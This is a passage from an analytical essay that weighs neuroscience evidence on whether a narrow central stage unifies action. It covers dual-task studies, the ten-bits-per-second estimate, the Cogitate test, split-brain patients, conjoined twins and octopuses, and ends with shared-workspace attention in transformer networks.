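In 2008, Mariano Sigman and Stanislas Dehaene looked for such a stage by recording brain activity while people did a visual task and an auditory task, with 0, 300, 900 or 1,200 ms between the signals. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. About the first 250 ms of the brain's response was the same whether or not the tasks overlapped. Interference appeared only later, which fits the idea of tasks queuing after perception.

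In a 2012 study by Sébastien Marti and colleagues, people responded as fast as they could to a sound and then to a visual target hidden in a stream of distractors. With the same stimuli, they sometimes responded to the target late and sometimes missed it. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, showed the same early visual processing in both cases. The cases differed after about 350 ms in the frontal cortex, where activity came late on the delayed trials and was absent on the missed ones. This frontal activity also depended on how quickly the person had dealt with the sound.

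This is good evidence that the two effects can share a late stage, but they need not always share one. In an experiment reported in *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets*, people heard two targets, saw two targets, or heard one and saw the other. When both targets came through the same sense, people often missed the second if it came 100 or 300 ms after the first, but they had recovered by 700 ms. When the targets came through different senses, there was no significant attentional blink at any gap. Some of the blink therefore seems to come from limits within vision or hearing.

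Marti and colleagues found that people can miss a sight that comes soon after a sound, but they also asked for a fast response to the sound. Choosing that response, rather than noticing the sound, may have occupied the general stage. If so, people can notice a sound and a sight at nearly the same time, which is hard to reconcile with a workspace that admits only one content at a time. Defenders of the workspace could reply that one of the two waits briefly in its own sensory system before entering.

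Some researchers dispute that perception escapes the interference. Duncan, Roberge and colleagues (2020), in *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing*, argue that work on a first target can impair perception of a second. They cut the second target short with a mask, and people identified it less accurately the sooner it followed the first. If they are right, the limit is less strictly central than Pashler's model implies.

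### Practice and the strategy account

David Meyer and David Kieras proposed in 1997 that the refractory period is largely a matter of strategy. In the standard experiment, the experimenter tells people to treat the first task as more important and to answer it first. Meyer and Kieras argued that someone who has turned the instructions for both tasks into skills can choose both responses at the same time, but may hold one back to obey the experimenter or to be cautious. Without enough practice, people would still be working from remembered instructions, and this would make the tasks interfere with each other.

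Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, tested this by changing the instructions. Eight students said "one", "two" or "three" for a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to match the position of a letter O on a screen. On trials with both tasks, the tone and the letter came at the same time. The researchers told the students to give the tasks equal priority and answer in any order, and paid them for speed. They excluded one student from the analysis for making too many errors.

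In the second session, doing both tasks at once slowed the spoken answers by 121 ms and the keypresses by 46 ms, compared with blocks of one task alone. By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials of each task, the delays had fallen to 11 ms and 4 ms, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Schumacher and colleagues then gave the same students the standard instructions, which put the tone first and treated it as more important, and the delay came back. They concluded that the students had been able to do both tasks at once and that the standard instructions made them hold one back.

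Defenders of the bottleneck have a good alternative explanation, which is that practice may shorten the decisions until they no longer overlap. Suppose each decision takes only 50 ms, and people need 100 ms to perceive the letter but 150 ms to perceive the tone. If both signals come at once, the letter decision runs from 100 to 150 ms and the tone decision from 150 to 200 ms. Neither has to wait, although the brain still makes one decision at a time. This could well have happened in the experiment, since the practised students took only 279 ms to press a key but 445 ms to say a number. It would also explain why the delay returned when the students had to answer the tone first, because the letter decision could no longer come first.

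Schumacher and colleagues tried to rule this out with eleven new students and a shuffled arrangement of keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. Some students still reached almost perfect time-sharing. But after six sessions, doing both tasks at once slowed speaking by an average of 96 ms and pressing by 56 ms, so most of the group can't have avoided interference. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the differences between students to how daring or cautious each was.

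Later work tends to support a lasting limit. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) describes two experiments that reduced features of earlier designs that might have hidden interference between tasks. Both found that performance was significantly worse when people did two tasks at once. Carrier Management (2026), a trade magazine, reports a study by the psychologist Torsten Schubert at the University of Halle in which people practised for up to 12 days. They became faster and more accurate, but Schubert concluded that the underlying processes still did not run completely in parallel. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* reports signs of a queue in the brain.

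The two accounts can be combined if tasks really do queue and people also have to manage the queue. Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, combined the refractory period with uncertainty about which task would come first, and found both a central bottleneck and evidence that people actively prepare for each task. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* similarly argues that the second task doesn't just wait passively, because coordinating the order takes up working memory.

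Whether the delay is structural or strategic matters for premise 3. If Meyer and Kieras are right, people keep their actions in order through a flexible rule about what goes first, and can partly do without the narrow stage. Because this is still a selection rule, it would fit the broader idea that selection matters more than bandwidth. But it would count against the claim that the stage's narrowness makes a person act as one agent.

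### Ten bits per second

The experiments above measure how long a decision waits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology instead estimate how much a person decides per second. Their estimate is about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

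Researchers who measure human information rates count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, the choice of key counts, but small differences in how hard the typist presses it do not. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

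For tasks with a known number of possible answers, the calculation is simpler. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so someone who memorises one has taken in 65 bits. Zheng and Meister used results from competitions to estimate several rates:

| Task | Information | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 bits/s |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 17.7 bits/s |
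| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 min | 4.9 bits/s |

Blindfolded solvers study the Rubik's cube before they turn it, which separates taking in information from acting on it. The two stages take about equally long, so slow fingers can't fully explain the low rate. Other estimates are higher, such as 39 bits per second for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, though the speech figure includes much of the redundancy of language. The figure of about 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate.

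Zheng and Meister started their estimate of sensory input with the eye. One cone, a type of light-sensitive cell, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, because the retina has already compressed the signal.

Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, roughly calculates that describing posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming that 14 groups of joints can each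 take 10 positions and that the body sets them 10 times a second.

That calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely and every moment as independent of the last. Real joints move together and smoothly, so the true figure must be lower, perhaps much lower. The objection is still sound in principle, and it matches the earlier evidence that much of the body's coordination happens outside the workspace. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that much depends on how the rate is defined. The rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes about the outcome of a given task, so an unrelated muscle twitch adds nothing to it, however much neural activity the twitch took.

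The ratio of a hundred million also compares an input figure that includes everything the cones could transmit, useful or not, with an output figure that includes only what affects the task. This difference explains much of the gap, though it doesn't make the low output figure wrong.

The figure of about 10 bits per second measures what a whole person produces, not the bandwidth between the parts of a brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about as much at ordinary firing rates. A brain can evidently exchange enormous amounts of information internally and still decide very little per second. This is consistent with the idea that bandwidth and unity are separate matters, but it doesn't show that a narrow stage causes the unity.

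A low rate also doesn't imply a serial limit, since someone could use 10 bits per second on one plan or divide them among ten. Zheng and Meister rely partly on the refractory period to argue that central processing is serial, so their estimate isn't independent evidence of a serial limit. They also point out that chess grandmasters consider possible sequences of moves one at a time, and that people at a party follow one conversation even though following many at once would be more useful.

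A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to explain the serial limit. Zheng and Meister cite a simulation in which just 2,000 neurons reproduce many findings about simple decisions, and they calculate that hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. They suggest that the limit may be inherited from early animals whose brains steered one body towards food, and that human thought reuses that machinery to move among ideas. This is close to the worry that the bottleneck results from having one body. But they don't claim to have identified the cause, and Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't have many thoughts in parallel.

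### Evidence for ignition

Workspace theory attributes the serial limit to ignition, in which one content takes over the workspace suddenly and completely, so a second has to wait for the first to fade. But the late burst of brain activity taken as a sign of ignition could also come from the work of answering the experimenter's question, so researchers have looked for ignition in people who aren't asked to report anything.

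Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, used trial-to-trial variation in the brain's response to sounds to test whether that response grows smoothly with loudness or is all-or-none. They recorded EEG while playing people sounds in noise, from very faint to clearly audible. If the response grows smoothly, a sound of medium loudness should produce a medium response on most trials. If it is all-or-none, the same sound should produce a strong response on some trials and hardly any on others, so the responses should vary most at medium loudness.

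From about 250 to 300 ms after the sound, the responses split in this all-or-none way, even when people were only listening. The late activity also predicted people's answers when the researchers interrupted them at random to ask what they had been aware of. Frontal areas linked to executive control contributed less when there was no task, so some of the frontal activity in earlier experiments may have come from reporting the sound rather than hearing it.

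This is fairly strong evidence for a sudden transition, and it removes an important confound. It is weaker evidence for a bottleneck, because the participants heard one sound at a time. To show that ignition explains the queue, researchers would also need to show that one ignited content keeps another out. Marti and colleagues came closer to showing this, because in their experiment the late response to the second signal depended on how fast people dealt with the first.

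### The adversarial test

The Cogitate Consortium ran the largest test of where and when ignition happens in the brain. Supporters of workspace theory and of integrated information theory agreed in advance what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the results from 256 people. The researchers scanned 120 with fMRI, recorded 102 with MEG, and recorded 34 patients through electrodes inside the skull.

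Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot a few targets, which made some categories relevant to the task and others irrelevant. The researchers then tested where the brain carried information about each image, how long that information lasted, and which areas synchronised. Workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, and integrated information theory to areas at the back of the brain.

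| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry the content? | Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects but gave little or no sign of which way a face was turned. Failed. | Activity at the back of the brain revealed both. Passed. |
| How long does it last? | Prefrontal areas responded when an image appeared but not, as predicted, when it vanished. Failed. | Some areas at the back stayed active as long as the image did. Passed, on the recordings from inside the skull. |
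| Which areas synchronise? | The agreed measure found no predicted link with the prefrontal cortex. A second measure found a brief one. | Neither measure found the predicted lasting link within the back of the brain. Failed. |

The most serious problem for the workspace account is the missing response when an image disappears. The theory's supporters had predicted a second ignition at that moment, because the content of the workspace would have to change. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the start and the end of an image, though 123 responded at the start. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that poor sensitivity can't easily explain this, because the same sites responded strongly when images appeared. The consortium declared no winner, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

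Some of the evidence for integrated information theory was also weak. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long an image lasted, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. The MEG data supported neither theory's prediction about how long the brain keeps the content.

Ferrante and colleagues stress that they tested each theory's proposal about brain areas, not its mathematical or computational core. A supporter could keep the idea of a narrow stage by placing the workspace outside the prefrontal cortex, or by saying that a vanishing image needn't trigger a new broadcast. But each change would remove some of the predictions that made the theory testable. The results therefore weaken the neuronal version of premise 2 but don't refute the premise. They have little bearing on premise 3, because nobody in the experiment had to choose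 between two plans.

### Two tasks that cannot conflict

In the refractory-period experiments, people had to make two decisions, but the decisions were always compatible, such as pressing a key and speaking a word. The experimenter also chose both tasks and told people how to combine them, so even simultaneous decisions would have been part of one plan. These experiments show that people usually make central decisions one at a time, but not whether a person would start to pursue conflicting plans if those decisions overlapped.

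The practised students come closest to a test of premise 3, but their results don't support it on either reading. If they still made one decision at a time, only faster, practice never removed the limit. If some of them made two decisions at once, they lost the limit, still acted as one person and performed better than before. That would be evidence against premise 3, though only for two simple tasks that they had practised together hundreds of times.

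Taking turns doesn't guarantee compatible actions. Someone who makes one decision at a time can still book a Friday flight and then agree to host a dinner that Friday.

A direct test of premise 3 would need tasks that can conflict and some way to disable the central stage. For example, one signal might call for the left hand to open a drawer while another calls for the right hand to close it. With the stage intact, the person should settle on one action or perform both in sequence. If the stage is what keeps actions compatible, disabling it should sometimes make the hands work against each other.

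## Divided, joined and distributed brains

Surgeons have produced something close to such a test. Since the 1940s, they have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the *corpus callosum*, the bundle of nerve fibres that links the brain's left and right hemispheres. The operation, a *callosotomy*, keeps seizures from spreading across the brain. It also removes most of the direct exchange between the hemispheres, but leaves the person with one body and the deeper parts of the brain intact. If people act as one agent because their hemispheres exchange so much information, a complete cut should leave two agents in one body.

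### What a complete cut changes

Each hemisphere mostly serves the opposite side of the body. The left hemisphere receives what a person sees to the right of the point they are looking at. It also receives touch signals from the right hand and controls its movement. In most people it also controls speech. An experimenter can therefore send information to one hemisphere alone by flashing a picture to one side, or by putting an object in one hand while the person's eyes are closed.

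In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga used such methods to discover the *disconnection syndrome*. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives the example of a patient who holds a comb in the left hand with closed eyes. The patient can't say what it is, because the hemisphere that controls speech gets no signal from that hand. But if the experimenter says to use the object, the patient combs their hair. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from opposing camps, describes a patient known as Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but had no idea why.

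Separating the hemispheres can even improve performance on some tasks. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, describe an experiment in which split-brain patients remembered two sequences of patterns, one on each side, while people with intact brains could not remember both. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, but people with intact brains were no faster. These patients evidently process what they see in two separate streams, though both streams can still contribute to a single plan.

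Some patients lose unity of action for a while after a callosotomy. Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*, report that soon after surgery the left hand may behave as if another person controlled it, a condition doctors call "alien hand". The problem tends to fade, and patients then lead nearly normal daily lives, although special tests still reveal the disconnection between the hemispheres.

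The alien hand is evidence that having one body is not enough for unity of action, which supports the view that something has to select which action to take. But the patients return to normal life without regaining a rich link between the hemispheres, which is a problem for the view that unity depends on one.

### The patient with one centimetre left

A surgeon in Germany meant to cut the whole corpus callosum of a man known as BT, but had to stop because a nearby artery was becoming congested. About a centimetre remained at the rear, in the *splenium*, which researchers mainly associate with vision. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compares BT with three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum.

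They used five bedside tests. Each had an uncrossed version, which a patient could do with one hemisphere, and a crossed version, which required the other hemisphere as well. In the touch test, for example, the experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient. In the uncrossed version, the patient pointed to the spot with the thumb of the same hand. In the crossed version, they used the other thumb to point to the matching spot on the other hand. (BT and LJ raised the matching finger instead.)

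The other tests followed the same logic. Patients said how many fingers the experimenter held up on one side of their visual field, and named objects by touch. They copied patterns with coloured blocks, a task people usually do better with the right hemisphere, so the right hand was the crossed one. They also made hand gestures on spoken command, for which the left hand was the crossed one.

On tests where guessing had a known success rate, Bekir and colleagues counted a patient as disconnected if the patient beat chance in the uncrossed version but not in the crossed one. They expected BT to pass the visual test and fail the rest. The table shows how many trials each patient got right, uncrossed trials first and crossed second.

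| Test | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers on one side | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | no result |
| Locating a touch | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
| Naming objects by feel | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |
| Copying block patterns | 8/8, 8/8 | 8/8, 8/8 | 5/6, 0/2 | no result |
| Gestures on command | 6/6, 6/6 | 6/6, 5/6 | 3/3, 4/12 | 3/4, 0/3 |

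BT showed no disconnection on any test. In a variant of the first test, the experimenter held up fingers on both sides at once, and BT judged correctly on 9 of 10 trials whether the numbers matched. NR was correct on 4 of 10, which is no better than guessing.

TJ had the clearest disconnection. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, although she could use her left thumb to locate every touch on that hand. With her right hand, she could not arrange four blocks into a square, and she blamed her eyesight. She then switched to her left hand and quickly built most of the patterns.

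The touch test gives the strongest evidence, because all three patients with complete cuts did much worse on its crossed version and TJ did 30 crossed trials. Some of the other comparisons are weak. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, only one fewer than BT, yet the statistical rule put them in different categories. NR also did well on the block and gesture tests with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation. The experimenters stopped some crossed tests early to spare the patients frustration, sometimes after only one or two trials.

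The tests measure whether information gets from one hemisphere to the other. Bekir and colleagues call its free passage "functional unity", but this differs from unity of action. None of the tests gave the hemispheres conflicting plans, so a patient could fail all five and still cook dinner without one hand undoing the other's work.

### How much the last centimetre can carry

In a 2025 companion study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured brain activity in the same group of patients. They scanned six patients at rest and compared them with 100 healthy adults (Petrova, 2025, *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*). Four had a completely severed corpus callosum, one had kept about 62 percent of it, and BT had kept about 10 percent.

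Two brain regions have *functional connectivity* when their activity rises and falls together. The complete cuts had greatly reduced functional connectivity between the hemispheres. In BT and the other patient with a partial cut, it looked nearly the same as in healthy people, even in networks for attention and thought that the spared strip was not thought to connect.

Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that the team had found unusual routes from the front of BT's brain to the back, where signals could perhaps cross between the hemispheres. Some signals may have had a shorter route. According to *Splenium of Corpus Callosum*, fibres in this region also link parietal and temporal areas, which do much more than process vision.

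BT had about six years to reorganise his brain before the tests, and earlier patients with similar cuts did worse. Funnell and colleagues describe patients who kept only a third of the splenium and could transfer only visual information. Bekir and colleagues suggest that these patients took their tests too soon, within about six months of surgery. Another patient, JKN, also had trouble with some kinds of transfer, but he may have kept a smaller strip than BT and probably took his tests within a year.

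*On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity* (Roland, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) provides the best before-and-after evidence, from scans of 22 patients before surgery and about a day after it. The six patients whose surgeons had spared the splenium kept most of the functional connectivity between visual areas but lost it between motor areas. Three of the 22 were scanned again two to seven years after surgery, and none showed any recovery. But only one of them had a partial cut, and that patient was a sedated four-year-old, so the scans don't rule out the kind of recovery that BT may have made. BT may also never have had a disconnection to recover from, since he was first tested almost six years after surgery.

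A centimetre of corpus callosum also contains millions of fibres. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, multiplied a density of about 370,000 fibres per square millimetre by an average cross-section of 689 square millimetres to estimate that an intact corpus callosum contains about 260 million fibres. If the fibres are evenly spread, the tenth that BT kept contains about 26 million. Using a different method of tracing fibres in scans from mostly the same people, they estimated a total of 110 million, which would leave him 11 million.

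BT's strip could carry 260 million bits per second if each of its 26 million fibres carried an independent signal at about 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's rate for a cortical neuron. Real fibres carry overlapping signals, so the true capacity must be lower. But even a thousandth of that total would be 260,000 bits per second, or 26,000 times Zheng and Meister's figure for a whole person's behaviour.

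BT's case is therefore good evidence that a brain can lose most of a very large bandwidth without obvious harm, but his remaining bandwidth was probably still large. The case doesn't directly support a broadcast stage, because his remaining strip connects two halves and nobody has shown that it carries one content at a time or that some process selects what crosses. Comparing him with the patients who had complete cuts can't show whether bandwidth or topology matters, because cutting the last centimetre removes both the remaining capacity and the last direct route.

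Funnell and colleagues describe an older case that is more relevant to what has to cross between the hemispheres. A woman had a callosotomy that her doctors thought was complete, but scans five years later revealed spared fibres at both ends of the corpus callosum. When she saw an object on each side, she could not tell whether their colours, sizes or shapes matched. But when she saw "break" on one side and "fast" on the other, she drew a breakfast, and she combined the two words like this on every trial. Funnell and colleagues concluded that the spared fibres carried some meaning but very little sensory detail.

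If they are right, a link too poor for comparing two colours can be good enough to produce one joint response, which fits the idea that a plan needs little bandwidth. But this is a single case, and her results on other word tasks were inconsistent.

### Everyday unity after a complete cut

Joseph Bogen, a surgeon who performed some of the early operations, remarked on his patients' "social ordinariness". De Haan and colleagues report that most of them behave normally around other people and feel the same as before surgery. Some researchers conclude that a complete cut never produces a second agent.

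In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested this with two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. The patients could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, and could recognise it well above chance, whether they responded with the left hand, the right hand or in words. If each hemisphere were a separate agent, they should have responded much better to things on their left with the left hand, and to things on their right with the right hand or in words. The patients could not, however, compare two things on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

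In the University of Amsterdam press release *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto said that "perhaps 1 bit per second" passes between the hemispheres of split-brain patients. This figure is not a measurement, and a good deal of information may pass between the hemispheres by other routes. If the figure were accurate, these patients would be strong evidence that unity needs almost no bandwidth.

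Information may cross between the hemispheres through deeper parts of the brain, which surgeons leave alone. Structures in the midbrain receive visual signals from both sides and can pass on roughly where something is. The basal ganglia, which may select actions, also remain intact after the operation. Alternatively, information may not need to cross at all, because each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. The hemisphere that saw a target could then point to it with either hand.

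Volz and colleagues emphasise a third possibility, *cross-cueing*, in which one hemisphere produces a signal that the other can pick up. A patient, LB, could name a number from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, where his speaking hemisphere could not see it. He took longer for larger numbers and explained that he counted silently until one "stood out". Volz and colleagues suggest that tiny movements of the eyes or face could also serve as cues, and that patients get faster at using such cues over the years.

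The hemispheres sometimes exchange information outside the body. Funnell and colleagues describe an experiment in which a patient saw a different word on each side, such as "tooth" and "brush", and then drew what he had seen. He often drew a toothbrush, as though his brain had combined the words. But he did this far more often when he could see the paper, probably because both hemispheres were controlling the same hand and adding to the same picture. When the words had a combined meaning that neither suggests alone, such as "break" and "fast", he never drew that meaning. The paper worked rather like Hearsay-II's blackboard, because each hemisphere could add to what was already there without a direct link to the other.

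Shared surroundings can also make separated hemispheres look connected. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and during 15 minutes of film. The film increased functional connectivity between the hemispheres well beyond the areas for sensation and movement. Two strangers watching the same film would presumably show some of the same synchrony, so the synchrony is not evidence of a common plan. But hemispheres that see and hear the same things and share a past may often reach the same decision without exchanging information.

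Pinto and colleagues argue against cross-cueing because their patients were no slower when information apparently had to cross between hemispheres. Volz and colleagues reply that years of practice could have made the cues very fast, and that Pinto and colleagues did not report reaction times for the spoken answers. The dispute continued at a symposium described in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). Miller's team had given some of the German patients a computerised version of Pinto's task while tracking their eyes, and found no sign of unified control. De Haan, who worked with Pinto, defended the original results.

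Practice may explain part of the disagreement. Discover points out that Pinto's two patients had surgery decades before the study, whereas the three patients with complete cuts in Bekir's study had it six months to three years before. If patients gradually learn to coordinate their hemispheres, both teams could be right about the people they tested.

The evidence is mixed on whether the serial limit survives the cut, which is the most relevant question for the claim about a narrow stage. De Haan and colleagues cite experiments in which the attentional blink seemed to span both hemispheres, which suggests that some limited stage still serves both. But they also cite experiments in which patients searched a display or did other tasks independently with each hemisphere. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching things on opposite sides but could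 combine them when the task forced him to go step by step. It proposes that he had lost a fast, automatic route but kept a slow, deliberate one. The slow route resembles a serial stage, but going slowly also gives a patient more time to cue himself.

If the brain's workspace lies mainly in the cortex, split-brain patients are a problem for premise 3. De Haan and colleagues note that each hemisphere has its own hub in the prefrontal cortex, so the neuronal version of the theory seems to imply that a complete cut leaves two workspaces. Yet most of these patients carry out one compatible plan at a time in daily life. Their unity would then have to come from selectors deeper in the brain, from cues, or from having one body and one history. This counts more against the idea that a single workspace unites their actions than against the idea that some form of selection does.

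Defenders could answer that one workspace usually dominates, or that everyday tasks rarely lead the hemispheres to different decisions. De Haan and colleagues propose an experiment that could test the second answer. A patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining a particular activity, and researchers would try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately with a scanner. Two independent decision-makers should often choose differently. The experiment would show whether such patients make one decision or two, which ordinary behaviour can't reveal if the body carries out only one.

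### A threshold for one mind

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, argued at the same symposium that the split-brain results support integrated information theory. As a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, the theory's measure of consciousness, Φ, falls for the two hemispheres together. At some point, cutting a few more fibres would take it below the value for one hemisphere alone, and one mind would abruptly become two. Koch thinks BT has not yet crossed this threshold, but patients with complete cuts have.

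The results fit this account, but they hardly test it. Nobody has calculated Φ for these brains, so the theory doesn't predict how many fibres BT needed. Bekir and colleagues also propose a threshold, but theirs is the minimum number of fibres a brain needs to reorganise after surgery, and it requires no assumptions about consciousness. The results for BT and for the patients with complete cuts would be the same under either account.

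Koch's account is also about experience rather than action. If he is right, patients with complete cuts have two minds, but most of them still get dressed, cross the road and hold a conversation as one person. People would then be able to act as one agent without unified experience, so even if a richly connected system had unified experience, that might not explain why it acts as one agent.

### Two brains that share a link

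The reverse of a callosotomy would be to join two brains and see whether two agents became one. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, come closest to this. Their skulls are fused, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures deep in each brain that relay most sensory signals to the cortex.

Relatives and doctors say that each twin can sense some of what the other sees, feels and tastes. Susan Dominus described in a 2011 New York Times Magazine article how Tatiana, who disliked ketchup, tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. Yet the twins have different likes and dislikes, speak for themselves and by all accounts are two people. Premise 4 would lead us to expect that two brains can share sensations directly without coming to act as one agent, and the twins are an example if these reports are accurate.

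This evidence is very thin. It concerns one pair of twins, and most of what is publicly known about them comes from family anecdotes, journalism and a television documentary rather than controlled experiments. The bridge between their brains may carry far less than an intact corpus callosum does, so a defender of the bandwidth explanation could say that the twins are two agents because the bridge carries too little. The twins also have two bodies, with largely separate limbs and needs, so anyone who thinks that unity of action comes from having one body would also expect two agents.

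### The arms of the octopus

Roughly two-thirds of an octopus's 500 million or so neurons are in its arms. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues severed the connection between the brain and an arm, then stimulated the arm. The arm still extended much as it does when an intact octopus reaches, with a bend travelling towards the tip. The arm's own neurons must therefore be able to produce the details of the movement. To start a reach, the brain may need to send little more than a command and a direction.

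The brain can also steer an arm more closely. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to guide one arm through a transparent maze to food they could see. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so it could not follow a chemical trail, and the octopus had to direct it by sight.

Together these experiments suggest that a central brain can coordinate fairly independent parts without controlling every detail. This resembles the hierarchy that Redgrave and colleagues proposed, in which a general choice at the top limits the choices below. The experiments are weak evidence for a workspace, because neither tested whether the octopus brain holds one content at a time or broadcasts it to the arms. They also involved only one arm at a time, so they don't show how an octopus keeps its eight arms from pulling against one another.

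## Trained networks that compare a shared workspace with all-to-all links

Cutting the corpus callosum removes capacity and direct routes at the same time, and surgeons cannot replace it with a shared workspace. But engineers can build two versions of an artificial neural network, one with links between every pair of parts and one with a shared workspace, then train both on the same task and compare them.

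Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment that began this line of work, in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. Many of their networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each piece. Normally, every piece can take information from every other piece, which is called *pairwise attention*. Goyal and colleagues treated each piece as a specialised module and replaced these all-to-all links with a workspace of a few memory slots. They made the same change in networks built from a few separate modules.

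### Writing to the workspace and reading from it

At each stage of processing, the modules first compete to write to the slots, and then the slots broadcast their contents to all the modules. The writing step is:

*M* ← softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*, where *Q* = *MA*, *K* = *RB* and *V* = *RC*

Each row of *M* holds one slot's current content, and each row of *R* holds one module's current state. *A*, *B* and *C* are grids of learned weights that turn the slots' contents into *queries* (*Q*) and the modules' states into *keys* (*K*) and *values* (*V*). A module's value is what it would write, and the match between a slot's query and the module's key determines how much of that value goes into the slot.

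Multiplying *Q* by *K*ᵀ, which is *K* with its rows and columns swapped, gives a match score for each pair of slot and module. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each query, keeps the scores from growing with *d*. Softmax then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the slot's total, so the weights for each slot add up to 1. The slot's new content is the weighted average of the modules' values. Learned gates set how much of the new content each slot takes in and how much old content it keeps.

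In this basic version, every module writes a little. Under *top-k* selection, only the *k* modules with the highest scores may write.

The reading step updates the state *hᵢ* of each module *i*:

*hᵢ* ← *hᵢ* + Σⱼ *sᵢⱼvⱼ*, where *sᵢⱼ* = softmaxⱼ(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*)

The query *qᵢ* now comes from module *i*, while the key *kⱼ* and the value *vⱼ* come from slot *j*, all through further sets of learned weights. The weight *sᵢⱼ* is how much module *i* takes from slot *j*, and the sum runs over all the slots. Every module can read every slot, but if there are several slots, each module can take a different mixture of them.

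Suppose three modules in a self-driving car each output a candidate steering angle as the car approaches a fallen branch. The first outputs 30 degrees left, the second 30 degrees right, and the third, which keeps the car in its lane, straight ahead. The workspace has one slot, which is empty, and the modules' match scores are 2, 1 and 0, respectively.

| Modules that may write | Weights (left, right, straight) | Content of the slot |
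|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 12.6° left |
| The top two | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 13.9° left |
| The top one | 1, 0, 0 | 30° left |

All three modules then receive the same angle, because there is only one slot to read. That angle is one of the original proposals only if a single module may write. Otherwise it is a blend, and a car that turns 13 degrees left might hit the branch it would have avoided by turning 30 degrees either way. Goyal and colleagues let five modules write in one experiment and two in another, so their workspace usually mixes contributions instead of selecting one. It limits communication but doesn't provide the kind of selection rule that premise 3 requires.

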